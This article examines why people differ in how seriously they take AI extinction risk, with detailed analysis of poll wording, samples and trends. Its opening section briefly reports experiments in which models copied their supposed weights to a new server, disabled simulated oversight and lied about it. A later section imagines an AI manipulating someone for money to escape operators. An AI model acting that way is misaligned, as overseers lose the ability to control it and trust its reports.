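# Why people differ in how seriously they take AI risk

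## What people are asked to take seriously, and why they might differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, diagnosing a disease, or planning and carrying out a series of steps. Scientists, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Some consider this one of the gravest dangers of the century, while others consider it science fiction. Much of the public takes neither side, telling pollsters that AI concerns them but ranking it low when asked which problems matter most. Psychologists, political scientists, philosophers and campaigners have offered explanations for these differences, not all of which are compatible.

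### The terms

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, above all harm from systems that escape human control or from people who misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives an example of safety work that involved both testing and safeguards. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

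In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the term "existential risk" its standard definition: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the debate over AI, it usually means human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The harm must be permanent. Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, though it would be horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. His AI example involves no malice. Someone asks a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

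Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. In a small-scale laboratory example, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models in the same research switched off simulated oversight and gave false accounts of what they had done. The researchers remained in control throughout. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

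Misuse is harm that people do by using AI, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her parents for money. Present-day harms are the damage AI already does, including manipulation, misinformation, bias, fraud and job loss. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that the monthly earnings of writers on an online labour platform were down 5.2 percent four months after ChatGPT's release. The study of such harms, and of who is responsible for them, is called AI ethics.

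These categories overlap. The cloned voice is misuse and also a present-day harm. A terrorist using AI to design a virus that could wipe out humanity would be both misuse and an existential risk, even if no one lost control of the AI. So when someone says they are worried about AI, we can't tell from that alone what worries them.

### One sentence from 2023

The best-known version of the disputed claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies are.

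More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* when it launched, according to Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They also included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The statement's signatories also include a US congressman, Ted Lieu, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

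Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then leading AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of publication, and neither had Meta's other leaders. Sceptics said the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and that people should worry instead about the biased and incorrect answers of existing systems.

The organisers kept the sentence short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that they wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The center also wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared it. But the sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, so people could sign it whether they feared engineered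 viruses or runaway machines, and whether they put the odds at 1 percent or 50. People who reject it may also be rejecting different things.

### Four ways of taking it seriously

A person can take a risk seriously by judging the outcome likely, by worrying about it, by wanting government to act on it, or by ranking it above other problems, which political scientists call salience. People often fail to distinguish these four in everyday speech and in arguments about public opinion, but a sensible person can do some of them without the others.

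A hypothetical hospital pharmacist, Ruth, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at 2 percent, so she tells a pollster that it isn't likely. But she says she is very concerned, because a friend's son works in the industry and what he said at dinner has kept her awake on a few nights. She also wants the government to make companies test their systems before release, since no regulator would approve a medicine with a 2 percent chance of killing every patient. Yet when a pollster gives her a list of national problems to rank, she puts AI ninth, behind problems such as waiting lists, her rent, the war on the evening news and the climate.

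If four polls each asked Ruth one of these questions and she answered honestly, they would record a sceptic, a worrier, a supporter of regulation and someone more concerned about other issues. Her brother might give the opposite answer to each. He puts the odds at 30 percent and calls AI the most important problem in the world, but he feels very little worry because he can do nothing about it, and he opposes regulation because he expects it to let a less careful country take the lead.

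A person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is does not determine whether they support a law, how worried they feel, or how high they rank AI among other problems. Bostrom judges how bad a risk is by its likelihood, how many people it would affect and how badly, and he adds that a risk is more serious if human action can change the odds. Someone who accepts a 2 percent chance of extinction may still oppose a law because they think it would cost a great deal and leave the odds at 2 percent. A dinner conversation can change how worried someone feels without changing their estimate. A new war can lower AI's rank among other problems without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

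Opinion research shows something like Ruth's pattern across whole populations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) brings together polls in which around 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI and broad majorities favour strong regulation. Yet most people consider a catastrophe unlikely, and AI ranks below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Different people could account for each result, so the polls do not prove that many individuals resemble Ruth. But they do show that it is risky to infer any one of these four responses from another.

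The 2023 sentence combines a claim about a risk with a claim about priority. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with it and why. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4 percent said that AI would not cause extinction. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. It would therefore be a mistake to count them all as dismissing the danger.

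### The candidate explanations

Each proposed explanation describes a process that would lead people to different views, and each makes a prediction that could turn out false.

| Explanation | Process | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey wording | The question steers the answer, so people with the same view appear to differ. | A change of wording changes the number who seem worried, though nobody has changed their mind. |
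| Knowledge | People dismiss the risk because they have never met the arguments for it. | Teaching the arguments raises concern, most of all among those who knew least. |
| Forecasts | People expect different capabilities from AI, at different dates. | Concern follows the forecast, and people who revise one revise the other. |
| Ideas of what AI is | Some people picture a tool and others an agent with aims of its own. | Beliefs come in bundles: those who picture a tool also expect an off switch to work. |
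| Burden of proof | People demand different amounts of evidence before they will act. | People who agree on the odds still disagree about policy. |
| Psychological defence | Thoughts of death, or of disasters unlike anything in experience, are painful or hard to hold on to. | Blunter talk of extinction brings more dismissal; familiar, personal examples bring less. |
| Interests | People lean towards the view that suits their income or standing. | Opinions follow what people stand to gain or lose from AI. |
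| Trust and politics | People judge the messenger before the message. | The same warning persuades or repels depending on who gives it. |
| Warnings and incidents | Vivid events make a danger easy to imagine. | Concern rises after a well-publicised incident and may fade with the news. |
| Limited attention | One worry displaces another. | People who hear about extinction care less about present-day harms, as the distraction hypothesis holds. |

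Several of these explanations can be true together, and a single finding often fits more than one. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (the last term is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety, as the knowledge explanation predicts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry may have led to the knowledge. This is an example of self-selection, in which people choose the experience being studied for reasons tied to their views. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving respondents different texts at random and comparing their answers afterwards. Field also found that certain views went together, as the tool-or-agent explanation predicts. Experts who expected future systems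 to be tools without goals tended to think that people could simply switch off a badly behaved one, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The survey therefore lends some support to both explanations but doesn't show which of them, if either, causes experts to differ in their concern.

People who read the same research and agree on the odds can still disagree about the burden of proof, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in their estimates. In the essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (machine learning, the branch of AI behind current systems), the writer suspects that most researchers in the field aren't confident that things will go well, but tacitly treat a good outcome as the default and think only overwhelming evidence should change anyone's plans. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments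 that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Psychological defence is an old explanation. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that scholars had neglected existential risks partly because they were averse to a depressing topic. Trippenbach and colleagues develop the idea, arguing that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They write as campaigners who accept the risk and want to know why the public has not mobilised. A sceptic would instead ask why some people are so alarmed. An explanation deserves suspicion if it is only ever applied to the other side, and most of those in the table could explain either alarm or the lack of it.

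Explanations based on people's interests can be made to fit almost any view of AI risk. *Why smart people make weak arguments* argues that incentives mislead both AI's promoters, who profit when others believe the hype, and its critics, whose livelihoods the technology threatens. One could argue that the executives who signed the 2023 sentence did so because talk of extinction made their products seem powerful. If they had refused, one could have argued that they were protecting sales. Because this kind of explanation fits either choice, it is useful only if it specifies in advance which interests should push which people in which direction.

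### Causes and truth

A psychological explanation of why people fear or dismiss AI risk does not show whether they are right. Extinction might still be very unlikely even if researchers proved that most people who dismiss the risk do so because they cannot bear to think about death, and the alarmed might still be right even if most alarm came from *The Terminator*. Similarly, a man may fear a particular bridge because of a childhood nightmare, but engineers would still have to inspect the bridge to find out whether it has a crack.

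For AI, the equivalent of the inspection is examining the arguments. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs three common sceptical arguments, including the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction, and assesses each on its merits, regardless of why people adopt it.

The origin of a belief does matter for one purpose, deciding how far to rely on the person who holds it. Hinton's signature gives a layperson some reason for concern if he signed because of what he knows about neural networks, but much less if he would have signed whatever the evidence. The same test applies to LeCun's refusal. Learning why someone holds a belief can therefore remove a reason for sharing it, but that isn't a reason to believe the opposite.

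Some of the causes of disagreement are also reasons for holding a view. Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. If a researcher is calm because she expects progress to stall, that expectation is both the cause of her calm and a reason for it, so the way to answer her is with evidence about progress.

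## How the wording of a question changes the number who seem worried

Much of the variation between surveys in how many Americans seem worried about AI comes from how the questions differ. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two years earlier, when researchers asked people in Britain to list the most likely causes of human extinction, about 9 percent mentioned AI. The two countries differ, and opinion may well have changed in two years, but surveys of Americans alone, all from the thirteen months to September 2026, have also put the worried share at 16, 41, 53 and 63 percent.

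### Four ways to ask about extinction

The 73 percent comes from a scale on which people say whether they are very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38 percent of US adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 percent were not. YouGov, which polls people online, used a similar scale with 2,177 US adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026. It asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, and found that 41 percent were concerned and 45 percent were not.

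Part of the gap comes from the verbs in the questions. Someone can believe that AI could potentially threaten humanity and also that people will overcome the threat. That person might well tell Quinnipiac they were concerned, but not YouGov. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because a respondent may choose "very concerned" if she thinks extinction is likely, or if she thinks it is unlikely but can't imagine anything worse.

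A likelihood scale removes that ambiguity by asking only about the odds. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. These three groups add up to 63 percent, but counting only the first two gives 37 percent.

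Journalists then reported these risk estimates as fear. Landymore (2026) titled an article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though it also reported that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), likewise describes everyone who saw a moderate risk as afraid. The respondents had rated a risk, and some of them may not have felt afraid.

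Likelihood questions also produce different results. In the Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 US adults on 23–27 October 2025, 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The samples differ, and some people may think AI could destroy humanity by wrecking civilisation without killing everyone.

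The figures fall much further when people have to compare AI with other dangers. On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 US adult citizens a list of eleven dangers and asked which, "if any", were "the most likely to cause human extinction". People could pick up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Robots or artificial intelligence came fifth with 16 percent, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

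The lowest figure comes from a survey that gave people no list of answers to choose from. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to fill three blank spaces with the things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58 percent of British adults would write climate change, 42 percent nuclear or similar weapons, 37 percent a pandemic and 9 percent AI.

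### One set of opinions, five percentages

One group of people can produce all these kinds of headline without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that each of 100 people has settled on a probability that AI will wipe out humanity this century. Thirty of them put it at 0.1 percent, 25 at 1 percent, 25 at 5 percent, 12 at 20 percent and 8 at 60 percent. They all also think that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance of doing the same. These numbers are invented, and so are the table's rules for turning a probability into an answer.

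| What the pollster asks | Who counts as worried | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you? | Anyone at 1 percent or more, since they would all say "somewhat" or "very" | 70% |
| How large is the risk? | Anyone at 5 percent or more, since they would all say "moderate" or higher | 45% |
| Which three of these dangers are the likeliest to cause extinction? | Anyone above 10 percent, since AI then outranks the other dangers | 20% |
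| Can you name three likely causes of extinction? | The same 20 people, except that half of them don't think of AI unless someone mentions it | 10% |
| Is extinction from AI more likely than not? | Anyone above 50 percent | 8% |

A newspaper could truthfully print any of these percentages. It could report 70 percent even though more than half the group put the odds at 1 percent or lower. Real estimates are also lopsided. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent.

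The closest real test of the example comes from two YouGov polls, each of about 1,100 adult citizens from the same panel. In late June 2025, YouGov (2025) found 43 percent very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Seven weeks later, 16 percent picked AI from the list of dangers. The gap probably comes from the different questions rather than a drop in concern, because a person can be concerned about AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone.

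The evidence that questions about concern and likelihood get different answers is weaker. In April 2023, YouGov asked the same 1,000 adult citizens both questions. Forty-six percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. The gap was larger for an act of God, which 62 percent thought likely but only 42 percent were concerned about. People's concern evidently doesn't follow from their likelihood estimates as simply as it does in the hypothetical group of one hundred.

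### Prompts, examples and agreement

Seeing AI on a list makes people more likely to choose it. When Rethink Priorities gave people three blanks to fill in, 9 percent named AI, compared with about 17 percent who had picked it from a list in an earlier YouGov poll. Climate change rose from 38 percent with the list to 58 percent without it, probably in part because most people filled all three blanks but ticked only about two boxes. AI's share fell even though people gave more answers. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why. People may find the idea plausible but not think of it unaided, or they may think of it but worry that it looks silly to write down. If the second guess is right, seeing AI on a list reassures people that it is an acceptable answer, and the 9 percent is too low.

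Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a pollster's statement. People without a firm view drift towards yes because it is quick and polite and, unlike no, doesn't take a reason. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 US adults online on 9–15 May 2023, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. Business Insider reported that 61 percent agreed that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, nearly three times as many as disagreed. The month before, YouGov had asked people to rate their concern instead of giving them a statement to agree with, and 46 percent were concerned.

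Agreement bias would produce a gap like that, but so might the difference between believing in a threat and feeling concerned about it. A better test would show half the sample the opposite statement, that AI poses no such threat. If 61 percent agreed with one version and 55 percent with the other, at least 16 percent of people would agree with whichever one they were shown.

Examples and conditions in a question can also make a worried answer easier to give. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the American campaign group Demand Progress asked whether people believed AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no, and 20 percent were unsure. The Politico poll also found 63 percent, but for a much stronger claim. Anyone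 who expects a criminal somewhere to use AI for blackmail should say yes to the Demand Progress question. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), half of 2,000 US adults thought significant harm to humanity was very likely "without proper safeguards", but someone could give that answer while fully expecting proper safeguards.

Yet loaded wording sometimes makes little difference. Early in 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and YouGov ran an experiment comparing three ways of asking people whether they supported a pause. Support was 57 percent when the question left out the letter, 61 percent when it mentioned the signatories and their fears, and 60 percent when it added the critics' case. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed an effect of several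 points. But a much larger YouGov poll, taken before the experiment and shortly after the letter appeared, found 69 percent support using the version that mentioned only the signatories' case. That is 8 points higher than the experiment found with the same wording, while the largest gap between wordings within the experiment was 4 points.

YouGov also checked whether the earlier questions in its larger poll had frightened people. The 20,810 adults in that poll had read about machines overtaking human intelligence and about the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" before they reached the extinction question. For the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about intelligence, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other dangers. In both polls, 46 percent were concerned. This counts against the idea that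 question order produced the worry, although YouGov made all the changes at once, so some may have offset others.

### Who answers

YouGov surveys members of an opt-in online panel, who are paid to answer. It then weights their answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education, race and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that the pollster leaves out. If people who enjoy technology are more likely to join an online panel, the sample will contain too many of them at every age and level of education. The published margin of error does not include this self-selection bias, because it covers only chance variation in who is sampled.

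Other pollsters choose people at random. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a panel that recruits randomly selected households by post, email, telephone and home visits. The Quinnipiac University Poll dials random telephone numbers, and in spring 2026 its live interviewers called landlines and mobiles (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Panel bias could affect polls about AI because the people who use AI most also worry more. In the April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 63 percent of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 percent of people who never used it. If the panel had ten percentage points more frequent users than the public, and ten points fewer people who never used AI, the concerned share would come out 2.6 points too high. Pollsters should care about an error of that size, but it can't explain a range from 16 to 73 percent. The highest figure,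 73 percent, came from Quinnipiac, which did not use an opt-in panel.

### People without an opinion

Pollsters differ in how easily they let people say that they don't know. The 73 and 25 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll leave only 2 percent without an opinion, while YouGov's 41 and 45 percent on technology leave 14 percent. If those 14 percent had been forced to choose and had split like everyone else, YouGov's concerned share would have risen from 41 to 48 percent. Even if all of them had chosen concern, it would have reached only 55 percent. A missing "don't know" option therefore explains some of the gap between the two polls, but well under half of it if the undecided split like everyone else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) keeps "don't know" and "not sure" answers in its percentages, so readers can see how many people have no view.

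Many who do answer may be forming their opinion on the spot. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, 40 percent said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all. Someone who has never thought about extinction has no existing opinion to report, so she forms one from whatever is on her mind at that moment, including the question.

Before naming any particular danger in the April 2023 poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23 percent expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity without having expressed concern about humanity ending. A named cause gives people something to picture, and YouGov attributes the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging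 a detailed story more probable than the general event that contains it.

Wording has less effect on firm opinions. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov asked about the demolition of the White House's East Wing for a ballroom, and randomly gave half the respondents a version that quoted President Trump praising the plan. Approval was 26 percent in both groups. The small differences in the pause experiment suggest that some opinions about AI policy may be fairly steady too. Opinions about extinction seem less firm, so a single percentage on that subject deserves less trust than one on the ballroom.

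### Asking the same question again

Pollsters have a good reply to most of these complaints. If a question inflates concern by 15 points every time they ask it, the inflation disappears when they subtract one year's result from another's. They can therefore tell whether the number of worried people is growing, even if they can't tell from such a question what the true number is, provided they keep the wording, method and kind of sample the same.

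YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are, "if at all", about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 and 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 36 percent by December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and then rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June, according to YouGov. Two polls with margins of error of 4 points each can differ by nearly 6 points through chance alone, so the rise in spring 2025 is barely larger than chance could produce. The earlier ten-point fall is less likely to be due to chance.

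The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It varies the order of the first two answers from person to person so that the order doesn't favour either (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the "more concerned" share as 38 percent in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026. Almost the whole rise came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. In Quinnipiac's telephone polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables).

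These series do not move together. Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024 while Pew's figure barely changed, which makes sense if people can grow calmer about extinction and stay uneasy about AI at work or at school. A trend in one kind of worry is therefore poor evidence about another. The method also assumes that the bias stays constant, but it may change as people come to associate "AI" with different things. Someone who thought of a film robot in 2022 may by 2026 think of the program that writes her emails.

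Few polls on AI risk can be compared over time, either. Our World in Data points out that most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment, and the best-known extinction figures come from different pollsters using different questions. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 32-point gap between YouGov's 41 percent in early 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent that September reflects people who changed their minds. Some of it probably does, since YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry in the same month as Quinnipiac's poll. Measuring how much would require asking the same extinction question of the same kind of sample at both ends of that period.

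## How people separate future catastrophe from present-day harms

Most people distinguish extinction from the harms AI does now, mainly because they think extinction is much less likely. Experiments testing whether worry about one reduces worry about the other have found no consistent sign that it does. The polling trends hinted that people distinguish the two, but they come from different people answering different questions, so studies that ask the same people about both kinds of danger are better evidence.

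### What people say when asked about both

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked people to rate statements about AI catastrophes and about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together. If people who rate misinformation highly also tend to rate bias highly, researchers treat both answers as signs of one underlying attitude, or factor. The existential and immediate risks fell on different factors, whereas all the statements would have fallen on one if people had simply liked or feared AI as a whole.

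The two worries may still be related, just as children's reading and arithmetic scores can fall on separate factors even though children who do well at one usually do well at the other. But the analysis rules out the idea that people see extinction as just another AI problem, like biased hiring software.

The 4,800 Americans in the last of the three studies thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so. They gave the two about the same score for impact if they occurred, which may be because the scale stopped at 10. Someone who rated mass job losses 9 could rate human extinction only one point higher. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 dangers. Both groups rated existential dangers, such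 as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. Because the two studies' results differ on impact, perceived likelihood is the more reliable way to distinguish existential risks from other harms.

Voters in that survey also connected risks that the researchers treated separately. Those who thought AI likely to cause a financial meltdown also tended to think it likely to cause a catastrophe, and those who expected misuse tended to expect geopolitical trouble. They may believe that one kind of trouble leads to another, or pessimistic people may rate all the risks as more likely.

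The most detailed ratings come from a German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,100 people rated short statements about what AI will do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on a scale from −100 to +100, giving about 230 ratings per statement.

| In ten years, AI... | Will it happen? | How risky is it? | Is it good or bad? |
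|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +68.4 | −66.1 |
| controls what messages we receive | +51.9 | +56.4 | −40.7 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +48.7 | −33.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −43.4 |

Criminal misuse was rated the riskiest and the worst of all 71 statements. German respondents rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than the loss of many jobs, which makes little sense if "risky" means how much damage an outcome would do. Across the whole list, how likely people thought an outcome was had almost no bearing on how risky they rated it, so the Germans not expecting humanity to be destroyed is a weak explanation for their lower rating.

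The last two rows show that, on balance, these respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years but did not expect it to destroy humanity. Researchers often call both existential risks, but a good part of the German public seems to think that people could lose control and survive. People can evidently doubt extinction and still put control first. When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI regulation should aim at above all, 45.3 percent chose human control and supervision, and 4.8 percent chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

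### Who does the harm

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of Americans surveyed were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing it. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

The poll question contrasts misuse with loss of control and does not separate present harms from future ones, so the 52 percent who chose misuse were not necessarily choosing present-day harms. Someone who fears that people will use AI to design a plague in the future belongs in that group. The 33 percent who chose loss of control might include someone annoyed that an AI agent deleted her firm's customer records last week. The poll does show that more people fear human misuse of AI than AI acting on its own, which agrees with the German ratings.

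People seem to make few distinctions among present-day harms. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups based on patterns in their answers to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six of the nine questions measured concern about particular harms: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The other three covered trust, regulation, and whether AI made people more excited or more concerned.

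The largest group, with 42.8 percent of adults, mostly answered "very concerned" to all six harms. Another 29.1 percent mostly answered "extremely concerned" to all six, and 17.5 percent mostly answered "somewhat concerned". The remaining 10.6 percent had scattered answers that leaned towards little concern. Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind and can't be placed on one scale. The answers on trust give this some support, because the somewhat concerned group viewed AI drivers less favourably than the extremely concerned group did. On the six harms, though, the groups seem to differ mostly in degree, and hardly anyone seems to be very worried about jobs but unconcerned about bias.

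Pew's questions did not mention extinction, so this study can't show whether people separate it from other harms. The most alarmed group also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems in their communities than the other groups did. If people had a limited supply of worry and AI used some of it up, one would expect the opposite. However, some people choose the strongest answer whatever the question, which would produce the same pattern.

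### Manipulation

Suppose that a chatbot sends affectionate messages to a lonely accounts clerk and talks the clerk into sending it £2,000. The messages could be the same in each of the following cases. If a fraudster runs the chatbot, this is misuse and a present-day harm. If a company has tuned a companion app to keep its users attached and spending, it is also a present-day harm, though a less criminal one. If no person wants the money and the AI system is raising funds to rent computers where it can run beyond its operators' reach, it would be an early step towards loss of control.

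Manipulation is both a present-day harm and a possible contributor to future catastrophe. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* describes a takeover scenario in which a superintelligence could use persuasion, among other abilities, to defeat any attempt to regain control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way manipulation could lead to catastrophe, without a superintelligence.

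The philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, the usual picture, an extremely capable system does something abrupt and enormous, and humanity dies out or never recovers. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI-caused disruptions build up over years and weaken the systems that normally absorb shocks, until another event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much.

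Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake video and personalised propaganda have spread so far that people can hardly debate rationally in public, and each successful manipulation makes its targets easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments step up surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could probably survive any one of these problems, but Kasirzadeh claims that they worsen one another through the economy, politics and the military, so the combined damage is much greater than the sum of the separate harms.

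The hardest part of this argument is showing that the damage would be permanent. Countries have recovered from propaganda, mass unemployment and war before. An accumulative catastrophe is existential by Bostrom's definition only if recovery fails, and Kasirzadeh leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work. Kasirzadeh therefore shows that such a route is possible, but not how likely it is. Even so, the possibility makes opinion harder to measure. A researcher who classifies misinformation as "immediate" and extinction as "existential" has already assumed that one doesn't lead to the other, and respondents who think it does have no way to say so.

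Survey questions about manipulation are ambiguous. The German respondents thought it quite likely that AI would control what messages they receive, but they could have been picturing a news feed, a censor or an AI manipulating people for its own ends. Pew's question about impersonation comes closest to asking about fraud. In the most alarmed of Rafe and colleagues' groups, respondents had an estimated 94 percent chance of answering "extremely concerned" to that question, compared with 74 percent for the one about job loss. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters who expected serious damage from a collapse of the information ecosystem also expected serious economic damage. AI researchers' answers did not show that link. This suggests that voters group manipulation with everyday problems, though the evidence is indirect.

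Experts also rank disinformation high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, each respondent picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Disinformation and influence was picked by 22.1 percent, close behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) and the centralisation of power (23.5 percent). Random picking would have given each risk 12.5 percent, and no risk was picked by as many as a third of the experts. Their top concerns mix damage already happening with dangers that could become catastrophic.

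None of these survey items distinguishes between manipulation by a fraudster, a company and an AI system. A survey experiment could do so by giving each person the clerk's story with one of the three culprits, chosen at random, and asking how much it worried them. If the answers barely differed, people would be reacting to the manipulation regardless of who or what was behind it, and the researchers' distinction between misuse and loss of control would matter less to public opinion than the Quinnipiac result suggests.

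### The distraction hypothesis

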